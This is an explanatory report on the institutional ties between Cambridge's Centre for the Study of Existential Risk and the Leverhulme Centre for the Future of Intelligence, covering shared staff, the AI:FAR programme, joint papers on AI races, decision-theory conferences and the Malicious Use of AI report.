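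The CFI case study lists him as a CFI project leader, with the date April 2015. Cambridge hired him that month, eight months before CFI had any money, so he must have taken his first post at CFI later, while he was still running CSER or soon afterwards.

Cave came from outside CSER. Cambridge hired him on 4 July 2016, about three months before CFI opened, and he does not appear on an older CSER list of staff, affiliates and alumni. He later took over Price's former title of academic director. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, a research organisation, had become executive director by 2026, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity (*Dr Rachel Adams*).

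By 2026 the centres no longer shared a leader. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists 27 people that year, none of them under both CSER and CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh appears only under CFI, as an associate director. Twenty of the people listed are from CFI and only two, Amadae and the researcher Shahar Avin, are from CSER. CSER's older list had nine researchers, so either the centre has shrunk or the institute has left out some of CSER's staff.

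### Researchers with ties to both

Several researchers also worked for both centres, but not always at the same time. The clearest joint appointment is John Burden, a computer scientist who studies how to test the abilities of AI systems. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI's page *John Burden* lists current posts for him at both CSER and CFI, on different projects. The two centres' staff lists link the other researchers to both but often leave out the dates.

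| Researcher | At CSER | At CFI | Joint post or move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Burden | Senior research associate | Programme co-director and senior research fellow | Joint; CSER later listed him as a former employee |
| Jess Whittlestone | Senior research associate, dates unknown | Senior research fellow, 2018–2021 | Unclear |
| Haydn Belfield | On the staff from January 2017 | Research fellow, dates unknown | Unclear |
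| Yang Liu | Research associate, dates unknown | Gave CFI as an address in 2021 | Probably a move |
| Matthijs Maas | Research associate, then affiliate | Associate fellow | Kept looser ties to both after leaving his CSER post |

An affiliation is much weaker evidence of a link between the centres than a job is. José Hernández-Orallo, for instance, was a senior research fellow at CFI and an affiliate of CSER, but the affiliation does not mean that CSER paid him.

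Researchers with different employers also worked together. "Mapping Intelligence", a 2018 paper on how to compare new kinds of AI with other forms of intelligence, had 16 authors. They included Price, Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin of CSER and the philosopher Marta Halina, who led a CFI project. CSER and CFI both list the paper, although its subject was much closer to CFI's work than to existential risk.

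### AI: Futures and Responsibility

The centres' main joint project is AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), which Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. It probably began in 2019 or 2020, while he was handing CSER over to Rhodes. The University of Cambridge described him as AI:FAR's programme director in its CSER case study for the 2021 assessment, and the examples of recent work on the programme's *Research themes* page come from 2020.

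AI:FAR aims to make the long-term effects of AI safe and beneficial. Its researchers first study how AI might have lasting or extreme effects on society. They then look for measures that would help across many possible futures, because nobody knows how the technology will develop. Finally, they work with governments, companies and other groups to put the most important measures into practice.

CFI divides the programme into four strands:

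- futures and foresight
- governance, ethics and responsible innovation
- safety, security and risk
- the global politics of AI

The strand on global politics also belongs to a CFI programme on narratives and justice. Belfield chairs it with Kerry McInerney, a senior research fellow at CFI.

Each centre hires its own researchers, who then work as one team. In an undated advertisement, *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight (Fixed Term)*, CSER offered a post of its own in the AI:FAR team, which it said included researchers from CFI. Applicants needed a doctorate in a subject such as law, economics or computer science, or equivalent research experience, for example in policy or industry. They also had to be able to engage with the technical side of AI.

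CFI's page on the programme lists 14 people, including Cave, Burden and Hernández-Orallo. It also lists Whittlestone, who left in 2021, but not Avin, although AI:FAR counts some of his papers as its own. The page therefore probably lists CFI's past and present members rather than the whole team.

In 2020, for example, as Covid-19 spread, Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the ethical problems of rushing AI into use during a crisis. Their co-authors, Asaf Tzachor and Lalitha Sundaram, both worked at CSER at some point. That year, Whittlestone and Carla Zoe Cremer examined which technical milestones might be warning signs that AI was about to have much larger effects. Also in 2020, Belfield, Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked with researchers at other institutions to suggest how AI developers could let outsiders check their claims about safety and ethics.

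In its undated *Recommendations*, AI:FAR urges countries with nuclear weapons to keep machine learning out of the systems that control them, and AI researchers to consider misuse when they choose what to study and publish. It argues that strengthening the regulators of particular industries would work better at present than creating an international body for AI, because AI techniques and uses vary so widely. That argument is more convincing for specialised tools than for the general-purpose systems AI:FAR now concentrates on, which people can use in almost any industry.

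Neither AI:FAR's description of itself nor CFI's page on the programme names a funder. Some AI:FAR members have their own funding. Beryl Pong, for example, holds a fellowship from UK Research and Innovation. The two centres presumably pay the people they employ, but it is unclear how they divide any other costs.

The programme's work in 2025 and 2026 is also hard to trace. Ó hÉigeartaigh's best-documented recent project is a paper, written with three co-authors, on how American technology companies have promoted the idea of an AI race with China. It returns to a subject he had written about with Cave in 2018. Transformer's article based on the paper, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, apparently appeared after the US presidential inauguration in January 2025. It describes companies making the case in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Transformer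 does not present the paper as an AI:FAR project, though the topic fits the strand on global politics.

He also leads projects to build cooperation with researchers in China on AI governance, and co-chairs the international governance programme of the World AI Conference. CFI was active in China by November 2019, when it launched a joint centre for AI ethics and governance with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

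### What Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote together

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) in November 2017, while Cave ran CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER. The paper warned about both the race to develop AI and the habit of calling it a race. Politicians and companies were increasingly describing AI as a contest for strategic advantage, sometimes a military one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that there was also real competition, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and countries such as China had announced that they wanted to lead the world in AI.

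A real AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and it could make conflict more likely. Talk of a race is dangerous too, because governments and companies that believe they are in one may act as if they are. Both dangers exist whoever wins, since a developer that neglects safety to finish first may end up with an unsafe system. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered how AI researchers could respond and, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, suggested more collaborative approaches.

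*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, jointly won the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society run by two American computing associations. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI companies and non-profit groups, sponsored the prize. Price was one of the four editors of the proceedings that included the paper, but that does not mean he helped choose the winner.

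The University of Cambridge claims that the paper also affected the AI company OpenAI. CFI hosted a workshop in Oxford in February 2018 with people from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. Two months later OpenAI published a charter that stressed avoiding competitive races. The university attributes this emphasis partly to the workshop and to CFI's publications, but the only evidence it cites is the charter. OpenAI's staff could have reached the same view on their own, and the university was writing for an assessment that rewards influence of this kind.

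The second paper, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), appeared in the new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In it, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that researchers had separated the immediate or imminent problems of AI, such as threats to privacy and biased algorithms, from more distant and less certain ones, such as the risk that AI would develop superhuman abilities across many fields. Each set of problems had its own community of researchers, and people often assumed that the two sets were largely unrelated.

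Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a mistake because the problems were connected in many ways, so people working on one set had good reasons to take the other seriously. A lack of transparency, for example, is already a problem when a court uses a program whose decisions nobody can explain, and it would be a bigger problem in a much more capable system.

This argument helps to justify CFI's broad remit, but it fits less well with CSER's, which is mainly to study the worst outcomes. If the two sets of problems are so closely connected, CSER needs regular contact with people who study today's systems. AI:FAR could provide that contact, though nobody seems to have said that the paper inspired AI:FAR.

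Others thought the paper's categories were part of the problem. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, published in 2020, accepts that the distinction can be useful but argues that researchers use it ambiguously and inconsistently. On this view, researchers do have different priorities, but the labels describe those priorities badly. This is a fair objection to dividing researchers into two camps and then asking them to work together. It matters less for the two Cambridge centres, because they had never divided AI by time alone.

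Price continued to argue for studying both kinds of problem after he left CFI. In October 2023 he and Connelly, then CSER's director, published a letter in *Nature* titled *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

### The conferences on decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how to make rational choices, especially when outcomes are uncertain. Computer programs increasingly make or guide choices that affect people's lives, such as which news they see or whether a prisoner gets parole. In *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*, Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) argued that the field could help people judge and improve such decisions. Decision theory already involved philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists, so it was a good place to start building the community that Price wanted.

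The conferences grew out of a Templeton-funded project at CSER, according to DECISION-AI, the organisers' website. That project was probably the one on extreme technological risk that Price directed. CSER also helped to pay for a smaller workshop at Trinity College on AI, decision theory and severe uncertainty. CSER reported that Price and Liu gave a joint talk there.

CFI joined when the conference series began in 2017, as did the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy. Liu and Price organised the first conference with Stephan Hartmann, a philosopher in Munich. ISPR Presence News' *Call* (2017) names all three centres as sponsors, along with Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy. The series then moved abroad, as DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence* records:

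| Date | Place |
|---|---|
| 28–31 July 2017 | Trinity College, Cambridge |
| 27–28 July 2018 | Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy |
| 26–27 August 2019 | Australian National University, Canberra |
| 13–15 August 2020 | Peking University, Beijing (cancelled because of Covid-19) |

CFI seems to have become more important as the series went on. It co-sponsored the Canberra meeting, and when the journal *Synthese* published a special issue in 2021 based partly on the conferences, Liu and Price both gave CFI as their address. Liu had earlier been a research associate at CSER. If the original money did come from CSER's project on extreme technological risk, it ran out in September 2018, between the second and third meetings, which may explain the shift.

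CSER remained involved in the project, however. Liu and colleagues thanked both centres for administrative support, and Liu and Price acknowledged money from Templeton and the Leverhulme Trust. The conferences were therefore a joint effort, but CSER supplied the idea and CFI helped to keep it going.

### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is harder to classify because not every account of it mentions CFI. The report, whose lead authors were Miles Brundage and Avin, examined how people might use AI to carry out cyberattacks, cause physical harm or spread propaganda, and suggested ways to reduce the danger. It came from a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its appendix lists FHI, CSER and CFI as the organisers. The University of Cambridge's case study of CSER mentions only CSER and FHI for both the workshop and the writing of the report.

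The university says the report encouraged OpenAI to delay publishing some of its results in early 2019, in case others misused them. CFI could reasonably have claimed some of the credit, but its case study for the same assessment does not mention the report. It does list both papers by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which CSER's case study leaves out. The university may have wanted to avoid counting the same work twice, so the case studies are an imperfect guide to who did what.

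CFI probably had a smaller part in the report than in the paper on the AI race, which the heads of both centres wrote and both centres promoted. The two centres organised the workshop behind the report together with FHI, but the report itself seems to have been mainly the work of CSER and FHI. It is unclear how much CFI contributed to the writing.

CSER's advertisement for the AI:FAR post later cited research on malicious uses of AI as an example of the team's previous work. If this meant the 2018 report, the advertisement credited the joint programme with a project that CSER and its partners had finished before there was any evidence that the programme existed.
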